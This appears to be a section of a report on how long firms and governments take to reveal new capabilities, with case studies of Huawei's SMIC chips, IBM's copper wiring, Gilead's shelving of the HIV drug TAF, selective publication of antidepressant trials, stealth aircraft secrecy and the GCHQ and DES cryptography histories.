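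In a modern transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, current flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins. Ahmad and Wagner found fins about 32 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart and about 9.5 times as tall as they were wide, then worked out how the chip was made. Chip makers draw circuits by *lithography*, projecting a pattern onto silicon with light, and SMIC's machines can't draw lines 32 nanometres apart in one go. The spacing in the processor's main circuits fitted more than one method, but combined with the spacing in its memory circuits it pointed to only one. In that method, SMIC printed lines 128 nanometres apart and used further steps to divide each gap into four.

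The research firm TechInsights went further with an earlier Huawei chip. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of manufacturing steps. A competitor that bought such a report would know roughly what SMIC had done and in what order.

Much of what makes a factory profitable can't be seen in the finished product. A working chip doesn't show how many others failed, how much it cost to make, which machine settings the engineers used or which approaches they tried and dropped. Even the visible features are measured from a handful of slices, and Ahmad and Wagner warn readers to treat their absolute measurements as approximate. An AI model offered over the internet reveals even less, since customers see its answers but don't get a copy of the program.

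### Patents as bargaining chips

A firm has to disclose an invention to patent it, but in surveys in 1983 and 1994, research managers at semiconductor firms rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from their work. Their firms relied more on getting to market early, on secrecy, and on skill in design and manufacturing.

Even so, they patented more and more. Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, found that the American industry's patents per million dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992. To find out why, they analysed the patents of 95 firms from 1979 to 1995 and interviewed managers and lawyers at seven.

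The interviewees said they feared that a patent lawsuit could shut them down. One chip can use hundreds or thousands of patentable technologies with many different owners, any of whom might sue. The United States set up a specialised patent appeals court in 1982, and its rulings strengthened patent owners' position. In 1986 Polaroid won almost $1 billion from Kodak and forced it out of the instant-camera business. Texas Instruments won cases over basic chip patents at about the same time and raised its licence fees. A chip maker with an expensive factory could lose millions of dollars in a week if a court stopped production, so manufacturers built up patents of their own to trade for permission to use other people's. Some negotiators simply counted the patents on each side. One firm that had owned 30 patents in 1990 went on to file more than 300 applications in a single year.

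If this explanation is right, the firms with the most expensive factories should have increased their patenting most. Hall and Ziedonis tested that on 34 firms with records throughout the period, allowing for firm size and research spending. In 1979–1983 the value of a firm's plant and equipment per employee had no detectable relation to how much it patented. By 1989–1993 a firm with 10% more plant and equipment per employee obtained about 6% more patents. Between the two periods, the link between research spending per employee and patenting almost disappeared.

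The timing fits the legal changes well, though a study of one country's industry can't rule out every other cause. The sample also leaves out IBM, Motorola and all foreign companies, because nobody could separate diversified firms' spending on chip research from their other spending. Firms that designed chips but owned no factories behaved differently, using patents to keep direct competitors out of their niches and to persuade investors to fund them.

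A growing number of patents may reveal little, which matters for the third delay, the time until outsiders know the method. The manufacturers were mostly filing on inventions they already had "sitting around", as one interviewee put it. Hall and Ziedonis quote an industry executive who estimated that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles, and that the licences would bring it no currently useful technology.

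### Why IBM announced copper wiring early

Given this secrecy, IBM's behaviour in 1997 looks odd. Until then, manufacturers had used aluminium for the metal wires that connect a chip's transistors. Copper has about 40% less resistance, but its atoms leak into silicon and ruin it. IBM's engineers found a way to cut trenches in the chip's insulating glass, line them with a metal that blocks the leak, fill them with copper by electroplating and polish off the excess. By 1995 the process was passing early quality tests.

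IBM announced on 22 September 1997 that it would put copper chips into full-scale manufacturing. It was then making them only on a pilot scale, and it did not announce the first shipments until 1 September 1998 (IBM, 1998). IBM also presented a working prototype at a leading technical conference before the end of 1997, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

Competitors learned from the announcement that a problem which had defeated the industry for three decades had a solution. In the models of research races discussed earlier, such news can encourage a rival to try harder. IBM had grounds for thinking it would lose little by announcing. Everyone in the industry already knew that aluminium was reaching its limits, according to the Chip History Center's *IBM's development of copper interconnect for ICs*, so competitors were going to look for a replacement anyway. Competitors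 who knew that copper worked also still had to learn how to use it. Tom Theis, who led the IBM team, told Discover's *The Year in Science* (1998) that the materials and the process had all had to change, and that the team had worked out "all the tricks" to make them fit together. Semiconductor Digest's *IBM's ASIC technology uses copper interconnects* (1997) reported that IBM officials agreed with analysts who put the company's lead at one to two years.

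IBM probably gained customers from the announcement. According to IBM's *Copper interconnects*, the company launched a service that day to help other electronics firms design copper chips, and a year later it offered to manufacture such chips for them. Designing a chip takes a long time, and the designers have to know early which manufacturing process they will use, so a supplier that keeps a new process secret until it is ready loses orders in the meantime.

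No published figure shows how much business IBM gained from its copper announcement, but the company evidently thought the approach worked, because it repeated it. It announced a move to a new kind of silicon base for its chips in 1998 and a better insulator to go between the wires in April 2000. Microprocessor Report (2000), which covered both, described competitors rushing to match IBM's copper. The gigahertz chips that AMD and Intel launched in March 2000, two and a half years after the copper announcement, still had aluminium wiring. They may have kept aluminium partly because it was good enough, but IBM had certainly not lost its lead by announcing copper. IBM could reveal that it had copper chips because it kept the manufacturing know-how secret.

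### Huawei's 2023 phone

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone called the Mate 60 Pro online. Its published specifications advertised satellite calls but gave no information about the power of the processor, as Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) noted. American export controls had cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer in 2020, and the company had since used American chips that lacked 5G. According to The China Project's *Huawei’s latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* (2023), the controls aimed to prevent Chinese firms from making even 14-nanometre chips. (The number names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller is newer.)

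TechInsights opened a phone and identified its chip within a day, and by 4 September its findings were in the news. The processor measured 107 square millimetres and had features that identified SMIC as its maker. Its fins, transistors and wires were spaced more closely than in SMIC's 14-nanometre process but less closely than in a 5-nanometre process, so TechInsights concluded that it was a 7-nanometre chip. SMIC had made it without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw the finest patterns and which the Dutch company ASML has never sold to China. Dick James explains in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that SMIC instead used older machines several times over to draw each fine pattern.

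Many analysts were surprised, although TechInsights had found an earlier 7-nanometre SMIC process in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. Mining chips are simple and repetitive, whereas the phone processor had large blocks of built-in memory and many other components, so the phone revealed how far SMIC had got and that Huawei could put the result in a mass-market product. It did not reveal a lead over American chips. In April 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the chip as years behind American ones, as Manners (2024) reported in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*.

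Huawei kept quiet mainly because of how the US government might react, rather than to deter imitators, since its foreign competitors already had better chips. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said at once that the discovery might lead to tighter restrictions. Huawei could avoid giving the US government advance notice, but once the phone was on sale, anyone could buy one and open it. The same thing happened with the Kirin 9030. Observers had speculated for months about how SMIC made it, until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question in December 2025.

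### A machine that nobody could buy

Teardowns work only on products that are for sale. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV machines. Eight months later, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, before Fouquet spoke. Its sources, who knew about the project and spoke anonymously, said that recruits worked under false names and that Huawei, which coordinated the effort, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing.

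This secrecy lasted most of a year and ended because people talked. Fouquet's forecast may still turn out right. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the machine was still years from production.

The project also provides the best evidence of how much know-how can't be learned from a physical product. The Shenzhen team could buy parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates worked on taking components apart and reassembling them. But the informants said that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without the inside knowledge of former ASML engineers. This is an extreme case, because EUV machines are among the most complicated products anyone makes, but it helps explain why chip firms worry so much about staff leaving.

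### The delays in each case

The table starts each clock at the earliest date on which the capability is known to have existed.

| Case | Existence | Use | Method | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's 1 GHz chip, from its first public demonstrations | None | More than a year | Factory process not published | No known briefing |
| Intel's 1.13 GHz chip, 2000 | None | None; on sale before it worked reliably | Factory process not published | No known briefing |
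| IBM's copper wiring, from the 1995 tests | About 2 years | About 3 years | Outline after 2 to 3 years; details kept in the factory | No known briefing |
| Huawei's 2023 processor | Start unknown; public within a week of sale | Start unknown; on sale from 29 August 2023 | Partly reconstructed after sale | No known notice to the US |
| China's EUV prototype, from early 2025 | Less than a year | Not yet available | Not published | Chinese government ran the project; no known notice abroad |

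These delays depend heavily on the starting date. If we count from IBM's pilot production in 1997 instead of its laboratory tests, copper wiring took about a year to reach customers and almost no time to become public. Intel's wait of more than a year was only partly a choice, because Intel spent some of that time turning a demonstration into something it could manufacture.

The last column is nearly empty because nobody expected a firm to brief a regulator about a faster processor. The Huawei chip is different because the US government had built a policy around preventing it. American officials may have had intelligence that they never published, but public confirmation came from a commercial laboratory that had bought the phone. The only earlier public proof that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips had come from the Bitcoin-mining machine.

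## Pharmaceuticals: a shelved HIV drug and unpublished trials

Drug companies can't keep their products' designs secret the way chip makers can keep their manufacturing processes secret, because chemists can identify the molecule in a pill and copy it. They therefore depend on patents, and a patent application has to describe the molecule years before the drug goes on sale. A company can still hold back the finished medicine or its trial results.

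### Why the molecule becomes public early

Drug companies apply for patents long before they know whether a drug works, because a rival may patent the molecule first if they wait. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application. In *Trials and Terminations*, a study of how drug companies react to each other's failures, Krieger (2021) notes that patents, scientific papers and company documents together usually reveal how a drug acts on the body and which diseases it might treat.

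The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also learns of a drug early, because a company must send it laboratory and animal data before testing the drug in people. The California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) describes the three phases of human trials that follow. Phase I typically gives the drug to 20 to 80 people to find a safe dose. Phase II gives it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase III enrols several hundred to several thousand people for one to four years. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval.

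These rules prevent a company from releasing a drug secretly, but they don't require it to release one. A company can stop after any trial phase, and its patent still keeps other firms from continuing the work, much as the established firm in Gilbert and Newbery's model could patent an invention and leave it unused. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but it can't order a company to finish developing one it has dropped.

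### Two forms of one HIV drug

Tenofovir stops HIV from multiplying, but it doesn't work when swallowed. Gilead Sciences has held the exclusive right to develop tenofovir medicines for HIV since 1991. It altered the molecule so that patients could take it as a pill, called tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF). TDF was very successful, but it damaged some patients' kidneys or bones. Gilead also had a backup, tenofovir alafenamide fumarate (TAF), which seemed likely to have the same effect at a much lower dose.

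| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | The FDA approves TDF |
| November 2001 | Gilead applies to test TAF in people |
| January 2004 | Gilead publicly names TAF as a promising candidate |
| October 2004 | Gilead drops TAF |
| 2010 | Gilead resumes work on TAF |
| 2013 | The first phase III trial of TAF begins |
| November 2015 | The FDA approves TAF |
| 2017 | Gilead's patent on TDF expires |

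Gilead tested TAF in one human trial before dropping it. The trial lasted 14 days and gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to ten. In January 2004, Gilead (2004) named TAF, under the code name GS 7340, as one of the products it was concentrating its resources on. That October, Gilead announced that it was ending the programme, saying that TAF did not look different enough from TDF.

The regulator therefore knew about TAF from the start of human testing, and the public knew by January 2004 at the latest. Patients waited for the drug until November 2015, 14 years after the application to begin human trials. Only part of that wait was due to the halt, since any drug takes years to test. People who later sued Gilead thought TAF could have been on sale by 2006, and Gilead's own revenue projections for a successful TAF began in 2008. The restarted programme took five years to reach approval, and at that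 pace an uninterrupted one would have finished in about 2009. By these estimates, the halt delayed TAF by six to nine years, assuming it would have passed its trials the first time.

### Why Gilead stopped

About 23,000 people joined the consolidated lawsuits that began in California's state courts in 2018, according to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026). They accepted that TDF was not defective and that Gilead had adequately disclosed its side effects. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer but shelved it to protect TDF's sales, then revived it in time to switch patients to it before generic versions of TDF arrived.

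Gilead's internal documents gave this account some support. Robbins and Stolberg (2023) reported in the New York Times article *How a Drug Maker Profited by Slow-Walking a Promising H.I.V. Therapy* that the documents showed a private plan behind the public explanation, and that the delay allowed Gilead to extend patent protection for its most profitable line of drugs. They wrote that TAF's patents run until at least 2031. In December 2019, the campaign group PrEP4All asked the US patent office to refuse TAF a patent extension because of this conduct, but the request failed (PrEP4All, 2023).

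Gilead (2023) replied that the newspaper had chosen its documents selectively, and that the documents recorded the kind of scenario planning all drug companies do. It denied that patents had determined its decision. Its executives had also denied this in the Los Angeles Times' *A question of timing* (2016). Gilead said it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living long enough for age to weaken their bones and kidneys, which made a lower dose more attractive. *The Perils of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by the legal scholar Richard Epstein (2025), rejected the claim that TAF's superiority was already clear in 2004.

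A 14-day trial in which 20 people took the new drug, TAF, could hardly have shown how much it damages kidneys and bones over time. Gilead's internal documents are better evidence that it considered the commercial value of waiting than that it knew TAF was safer, and no court ruled on its motive.

Both sides nevertheless rely on the replacement effect. Gilead told the court that it would have gone "all-in on TAF" if the trial had shown a meaningful improvement. It expected TAF to take sales from TDF, but a better drug would also have drawn new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. A drug that was no better would only have taken TDF's customers. The two sides disagree about how good TAF looked in 2004 and whether Gilead always meant to return to it.

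Gilead estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million. To break even, it would have needed a 10% chance of success if all of the extra $1 billion had been profit, or a 25% chance if 40% of it had been. On those figures, dropping TAF made commercial sense only if Gilead thought the odds were poor, had better uses for the money, or expected to gain by waiting.

An invented example shows how delaying a launch could raise profits. Suppose TDF earns 100 a year under patent and 10 a year once generics arrive. If Gilead launches TAF early, most buyers switch from TDF and the two drugs together earn 105, so the launch adds only 5 a year. If enough patients have moved to TAF by the time the TDF patent ends, the two drugs together earn 60 where TDF alone would have earned 10, so TAF adds 50 a year. The most profitable time to launch is therefore shortly before the old patent expires.

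The dates fit this pattern, since TAF won approval about two years before TDF's patent ran out. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, annual sales of TDF drugs peaked at $10.7 billion in 2016, and sales of TAF drugs totalled $53.7 billion by the end of 2021. But the dates also fit Gilead's explanation about ageing patients, so they don't show which account is right.

Competitors could do little to shorten the delay. Other firms sold other kinds of HIV drug, but none could sell TAF, so the monthly chance in the holding condition that a rival would launch it first was close to zero. Gilead did face a threat from generic TDF, but it could see the date of that threat years ahead. It could announce TAF's existence in 2004 without risking that someone else would launch the drug. The case shows how long a firm can wait when nobody else may sell the product, but not what Gilead would have done with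 a rival close behind.

### The California rulings

The trial court refused to dismiss the case. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024), decided on 9 January, the California Court of Appeal let the negligence claim continue, holding that a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care can go beyond selling a product without defects. It threw out the claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed what it knew about TAF, ruling that Gilead had no duty to tell TDF users about TAF because they could not yet have taken it.

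The California Supreme Court reversed the negligence ruling on 3 August 2026 and ordered judgment for Gilead on every claim. Six of the seven justices agreed with that result. Justice Groban's majority opinion reasoned that a company can't know whether a new drug is safer than an old one before phase III trials and FDA approval, so it can't foresee that a delay will hurt anyone. The majority also feared that if companies had a duty to continue developing such drugs, they might stop testing backup drugs in case early results later appeared in a lawsuit, or neglect untreated diseases to make small improvements to existing medicines. Chief Justice Guerrero reached the same result on the simpler ground that someone who sues a manufacturer over a product must show a defect in it.

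The majority also asked when a company has "invented" a drug. The date could be when a chemist conceives of the molecule, when a laboratory makes it, or when someone tests it in animals or people. For TAF, the choice of date changes the length of the delay by several years.

Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, pointed out that a drug company supplies the FDA with its safety data, so approval gives the company little knowledge it did not already have. Evans also argued that a patent removes the ordinary pressure to release a better product. The majority thought that pressure was adequate and noted that the plaintiffs had acknowledged companies' "ample" incentives to sell safer drugs. The dissent is more persuasive on this point. A safer drug can win market share from rivals, but that matters little to a company that competes mainly with itself in the relevant molecule.

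The California Supreme Court's ruling may leave open whether a company is protected once it has finished phase III. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) observes that the majority's reasoning depends heavily on how little testing TAF had undergone. Evans, however, read the ruling as protecting a company even after phase III.

### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

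Unlike TAF, which patients were still waiting for, antidepressants were already on sale, but the public lacked information about how well they worked. The FDA had this information because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application, so it knows that a trial took place even if the result disappoints.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews to find out what had happened to such trials. They listed every placebo-controlled trial in the reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, a total of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. They then searched the literature for articles matching each trial and contacted the companies about any trial without one. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the resulting counts.

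| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, same verdict | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 antidepressant trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%. The published trials also exaggerated the benefit by 32%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the benefit of individual drugs was between 10% and 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. The share of trials that went unpublished ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion.

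The FDA could approve these drugs despite knowing about the failed trials because it ordinarily asks for at least two sound trials that show a drug works, and further failures don't automatically cancel those successes. The findings show that doctors were choosing between antidepressants on the basis of a favorable selection of the evidence, but they don't prove that the drugs are useless.

Published articles could also hide a trial's negative result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the sample to 105 trials and found ten negative ones that had been reported as positive. Some articles omitted unfavourable results, and others replaced the planned main measurement with one on which the trial had succeeded. Nobody could have detected this from the articles alone. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* describes another method, in which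 a company publishes a failed trial only in a combined analysis with successful ones.

Companies may never have submitted some results, and journals may have rejected others as dull. The counts don't show which happened to each unpublished trial. But only a trial's authors can change its main measurement.

Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, applied the same method to 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with about one in ten negative trials in the older group. The gap between drug and placebo, divided by the normal spread of patients' scores, was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. That exaggeration of 0.05 was half the figure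 for the older drugs. The sample is small, however, and all four drugs treat the same illness.

Research of this kind depends on the FDA releasing its reviews, which it does for drugs it approves. When a company abandons a drug after a failed or ambiguous trial, as Gilead did with TAF in 2004, outsiders have no such review to read.

### The 2007 registration law

Congress tried to close this gap with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors must register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs beyond phase I on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post a summary of the results there within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main measurement. The government can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to report. Regulations that took effect in 2017 extended the duty to post results to trials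 of drugs that the FDA had not approved.

Dye's model depends on outsiders not knowing whether a firm has any news to hide. Trial registration removes that doubt, because anyone can see that a result is due and notice if it is missing. As a concession to commercial secrecy, the rules let a company still seeking approval for a drug apply to postpone its results, usually by up to two more years. The public may therefore wait longest at the stage when rivals would learn the most.

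Many sponsors have missed the deadline. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in The Lancet that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals did. By then, the government had never fined anyone under the law. These figures are more than six years old, and the missing results were not necessarily unfavorable. But the figures show that more than a third of results can go unreported when a legal duty to disclose isn't enforced.

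The law also covers only trials that take place, so it would not have required Gilead to run a phase III trial of TAF in 2004 or to tell patients why it hadn't.

### What a failed trial teaches competitors

Companies have a reason to hide bad results from doctors, who might prescribe something else, and may also want to hide them from rivals. Krieger measured how much rivals learn, using 10,639 projects that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Krieger checked whether companies with related projects became more likely to drop them in the two quarters after a competitor announced it was giving up on a drug, compared with similar projects of the same age that had received no such news.

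The answer depended on how the two drugs were related.

| The abandoned rival drug | Change in the chance of dropping one's own drug |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same biological target | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different biological target | No clear change |

In an average quarter, companies dropped 1.2% of the projects, so a 109% increase raises that to roughly 2.5%. When a rival dropped a drug for the same disease and target, the warning about the science clearly outweighed the appeal of having more of the market left to the remaining companies. Companies became more willing to continue only when a rival with a different approach dropped out and few other competitors were left. Companies that had already reached phase III did not react to phase II failures elsewhere, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

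In the spring of 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics, which was testing a drug of the same type, stopped its own melanoma trial and cited epacodastat's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a similar drug that it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

Krieger found no rise in cancellations before a rival's announcement, and the jump among the closest competitors came within six months after it. That timing is hard to explain unless companies were mostly reacting to the news, rather than cancelling similar drugs that happened to fail at about the same time for the same reasons. Krieger roughly estimates that without learning from rivals, companies would have run 1,683 more quarters of phase II trials, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

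This money measures what disclosure is worth to competitors, and the company that discloses receives none of it. If that company has another drug for the same disease, it may even gain when rivals keep spending on the approach it abandoned. The disclosure cost that economists usually associate with good news therefore applies to failures as well.

Drug companies can also keep failures quiet, even with regulators, registries and commercial services tracking them. Of the projects that Krieger could follow for a full eight years, companies announced the end of 37%, moved 20% into phase III, and did neither with the other 43%. Krieger calls projects that never advance and never officially end "zombie projects", though some of the 43% may still have been active. When companies do announce a failure, they may give little detail, and a scientific paper explaining it may appear years later or not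 at all, so rivals often learn that a drug has failed long before they can find out why.

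## Defence contracting: stealth aircraft and secret cryptography

Gilead could wait eleven years to return to a better drug because no rival could sell it. A defence contractor is under even less pressure, because its only customer may want the product hidden and pay to keep it that way. The contractor then loses no sales by waiting, which removes the biggest cost in the holding condition. Such a secret usually lasts until the government chooses to reveal it or someone else makes the same discovery.

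### How to hide an aircraft from radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo. Its detection distance is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects those waves, so cutting the reflection to a sixteenth only halves the distance. To reduce the distance from 200 kilometres to 20, designers must cut the reflection to one ten-thousandth, which is why small improvements to ordinary aircraft had achieved so little.

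In 1975 engineers at Lockheed's Skunk Works, the company's secret design shop in California, found a way to make an aircraft hard to detect by radar. They built it out of flat panels, tilted so that nearly all of the echo bounced away from the radar, and wrote a program to calculate what remained. For the waves scattered by the panels' edges, they used equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962 and the US Air Force had translated in 1971. An important part of the method had been public for more than a decade in the Soviet Union, the country the aircraft was meant to attack. The secrets were that the idea worked and how to make a plane with such a shape fly.

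### Competing for work that nobody could advertise

In 1974 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked several aircraft makers how they would design a plane that radar could hardly see. It did not ask Lockheed, which had not built a new fighter for years. Lockheed's best qualification was its work on reducing the radar reflection of spy planes, but it had done that work for the CIA and could not mention it. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recalled in a 1994 memoir that Lockheed had to get the CIA's permission to show DARPA the results. It then joined the contest at its own expense.

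DARPA narrowed the field to Lockheed and Northrop, and in 1976 both put full-size models on a pole at a radar range in New Mexico. According to Rich, Lockheed's model reflected so little radar that the pole showed up more brightly, and the company had to build a better pole. Lockheed won, and its small test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. The Air Force ordered a combat version, the F-117, in November 1978.

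The companies in this contest did compete, but only a handful of officials with the right clearances saw their work. Northrop lost but still benefited, because those officials had seen what it could do. It won a contract for another secret test aircraft, Tacit Blue, and in 1981 the contract for the B-2 bomber. A company has good reason to keep such a customer's secrets, since it could lose the next contract over a leak.

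Firms outside this circle had to work out what others already knew. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build the A-12 stealth attack plane, then cancelled the project three years later, when it was late and far over budget. The companies argued in court that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth from earlier programmes. In 2011 the US Supreme Court decided that judges could not settle that question without exposing military secrets, and left both sides where they stood. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were right, but the lawsuit suggests that secrecy can keep a method from the government's own suppliers as well as its enemies.

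### What the public learned in 1980 and 1988

By August 1980 newspapers and television had begun reporting that the United States could build aircraft that evaded radar. On 22 August, less than three years after Have Blue's first flight, the defense secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed it. He said that more people had learned the secret because the programme had grown and Congress was debating a new bomber, but he gave no details of how the technology worked.

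The disclosure also came ten weeks before a presidential election. President Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and Republicans accused the administration of giving away a secret to defend that decision.

The F-117 itself stayed hidden for much longer. It first flew on 18 June 1981 and was ready for combat in October 1983. The Pentagon acknowledged it only on 10 November 1988, more than seven years after the first flight, and released one blurry photograph. The squadron flew from a remote base in Nevada, almost always at night. Many people still suspected that a stealth fighter existed. In 1986 Testors sold a plastic model of one, called the F-19, with smooth curves that looked nothing like the real plane.

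The first delay for the F-117 therefore has two reasonable lengths. An interested newspaper reader could have known by 1980 that such a plane was possible, and by the mid-1980s that one probably existed, but had no official confirmation or accurate idea of its shape until 1988. Tacit Blue stayed secret longer, from its first flight in February 1982 until April 1996, and even its existence drew little attention. Boeing spent its own money on another stealth aircraft, the Bird of Prey, which it flew in 1996 and revealed in 2002.

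The third delay has not fully ended. The Air Force put the F-117 on display in 1990, after which anyone could study its panels, and Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and kept the wreckage. The United States has still not published the details of the aircraft's coatings.

### Who in the government knew

The government commissioned the aircraft before they existed, so the fourth delay was zero, but only for the few people in government who knew about them. The Air Force and DARPA ran stealth work as a *special access programme*, in which officials must approve each person by name, even if that person already has a security clearance. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, oversaw it, and only a few members of Congress and their staff received briefings. Most of the legislators who voted on the defence budget did not know what the money for this programme bought.

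Congress tightened these rules in December 1987 with a law that requires the Pentagon to report on its special access programmes to the defence committees every year and to notify them before starting a new one. The defence secretary can still withhold particularly sensitive information from the full committees and give it only to their chairs and senior opposition members. A firm can therefore disclose a capability to its government customer without most of the legislators who oversee that government learning about it.

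### Showing a weapon or saving it

A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but an enemy who does know can prepare for it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long in the winter 2019–20 issue of *International Security*, examines this tradeoff using Cold War cases. It argues that a state gains political leverage by revealing a hidden capability but loses military advantage if the adversary finds a countermeasure. The decision depends mostly on whether the state has other capabilities that would do the same job, and on how quickly and effectively the adversary is likely to respond. A state can reveal a capability that it could replace or that the adversary could do little about, but it hides one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, so that it still works in a war.

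An example invented for this report shows why a state might reveal only part of a secret. Suppose a war would cost a country 1,000. A stealth aircraft reduces that cost by 200 if it surprises the enemy, by 160 if the enemy knows only that it exists, and by 80 if the enemy knows how it works. Knowing about the aircraft also makes the enemy more cautious, which lowers the chance of war from 10% to 9%.

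| What the enemy knows | Chance of war | Cost of a war | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 800 | 80.0 |
| That the aircraft exists | 9% | 840 | 75.6 |
| How it works | 9% | 920 | 82.8 |

With these numbers, the best choice is to announce the aircraft and hide the method. Brown's 1980 statement did roughly that for stealth in general, and the secrecy around the F-117 kept Soviet air-defence planners from learning what they would most have wanted to know. The theory fits the content of the announcement better than its timing, which was due in large part to leaks and possibly to the election.

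The closest parallel among commercial firms is IBM's copper announcement, in which IBM also revealed to rivals that something worked without revealing how to do it. IBM, however, made its announcement to win customers.

### Public-key encryption, discovered twice

Mathematics is harder to keep secret than an aircraft, because a rival can discover it without a factory and may already be working on the same problem. The clearest example is from GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts and protects communications.

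Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote a paper arguing that this was unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a second, private key for unlocking them. Ellis proved that such a scheme could exist but did not have a practical one.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. A toy example of the general form used today starts with the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The recipient publishes 33 and the exponent 3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient, who knows the two primes, can work out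 the private exponent, 7. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Nobody is known to have factored a well-chosen product 600 digits long.

In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also of GCHQ, found another method, which lets two people agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens. In a small example, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, computes 2³ = 8 and sends 8. Bob secretly picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Alice raises 5 to the power of 3, Bob raises 8 to the power of 4, and when they divide by 11 both get a remainder of 4, which is their secret number. The eavesdropper has seen 8 and 5 but neither private number. With very large numbers, working out the private numbers from the ones sent is impractical.

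GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about these ideas but made little use of them, as they needed more calculation than the machines of the time could easily do. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and Williamson's method in November 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a scheme equivalent to Cocks's. It became known as RSA, after their initials, and they patented it and founded a company based on it. GCHQ did not make its own work public until December 1997, a month after Ellis died, when it released a history he had written ten years earlier.

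### The attack that IBM knew about

A *cipher* is a procedure for scrambling messages with a key. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as its Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA had reviewed the design, and neither organisation would explain how they had chosen its substitution tables, which do most of the scrambling. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables.

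IBM's designers had in fact strengthened the tables against an attack that was not yet publicly known. In this attack, now called *differential cryptanalysis*, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference changes. Ciphers like DES mix in the key by flipping some of a message's bits. For example, the messages 0110 and 0101 differ in their last two bits. The key 1010 turns them into 1100 and 1111, which still differ in only those bits, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. The substitution tables then change the difference, but in a weak table some results come up more often than they would by chance. By collecting many pairs, the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the key.

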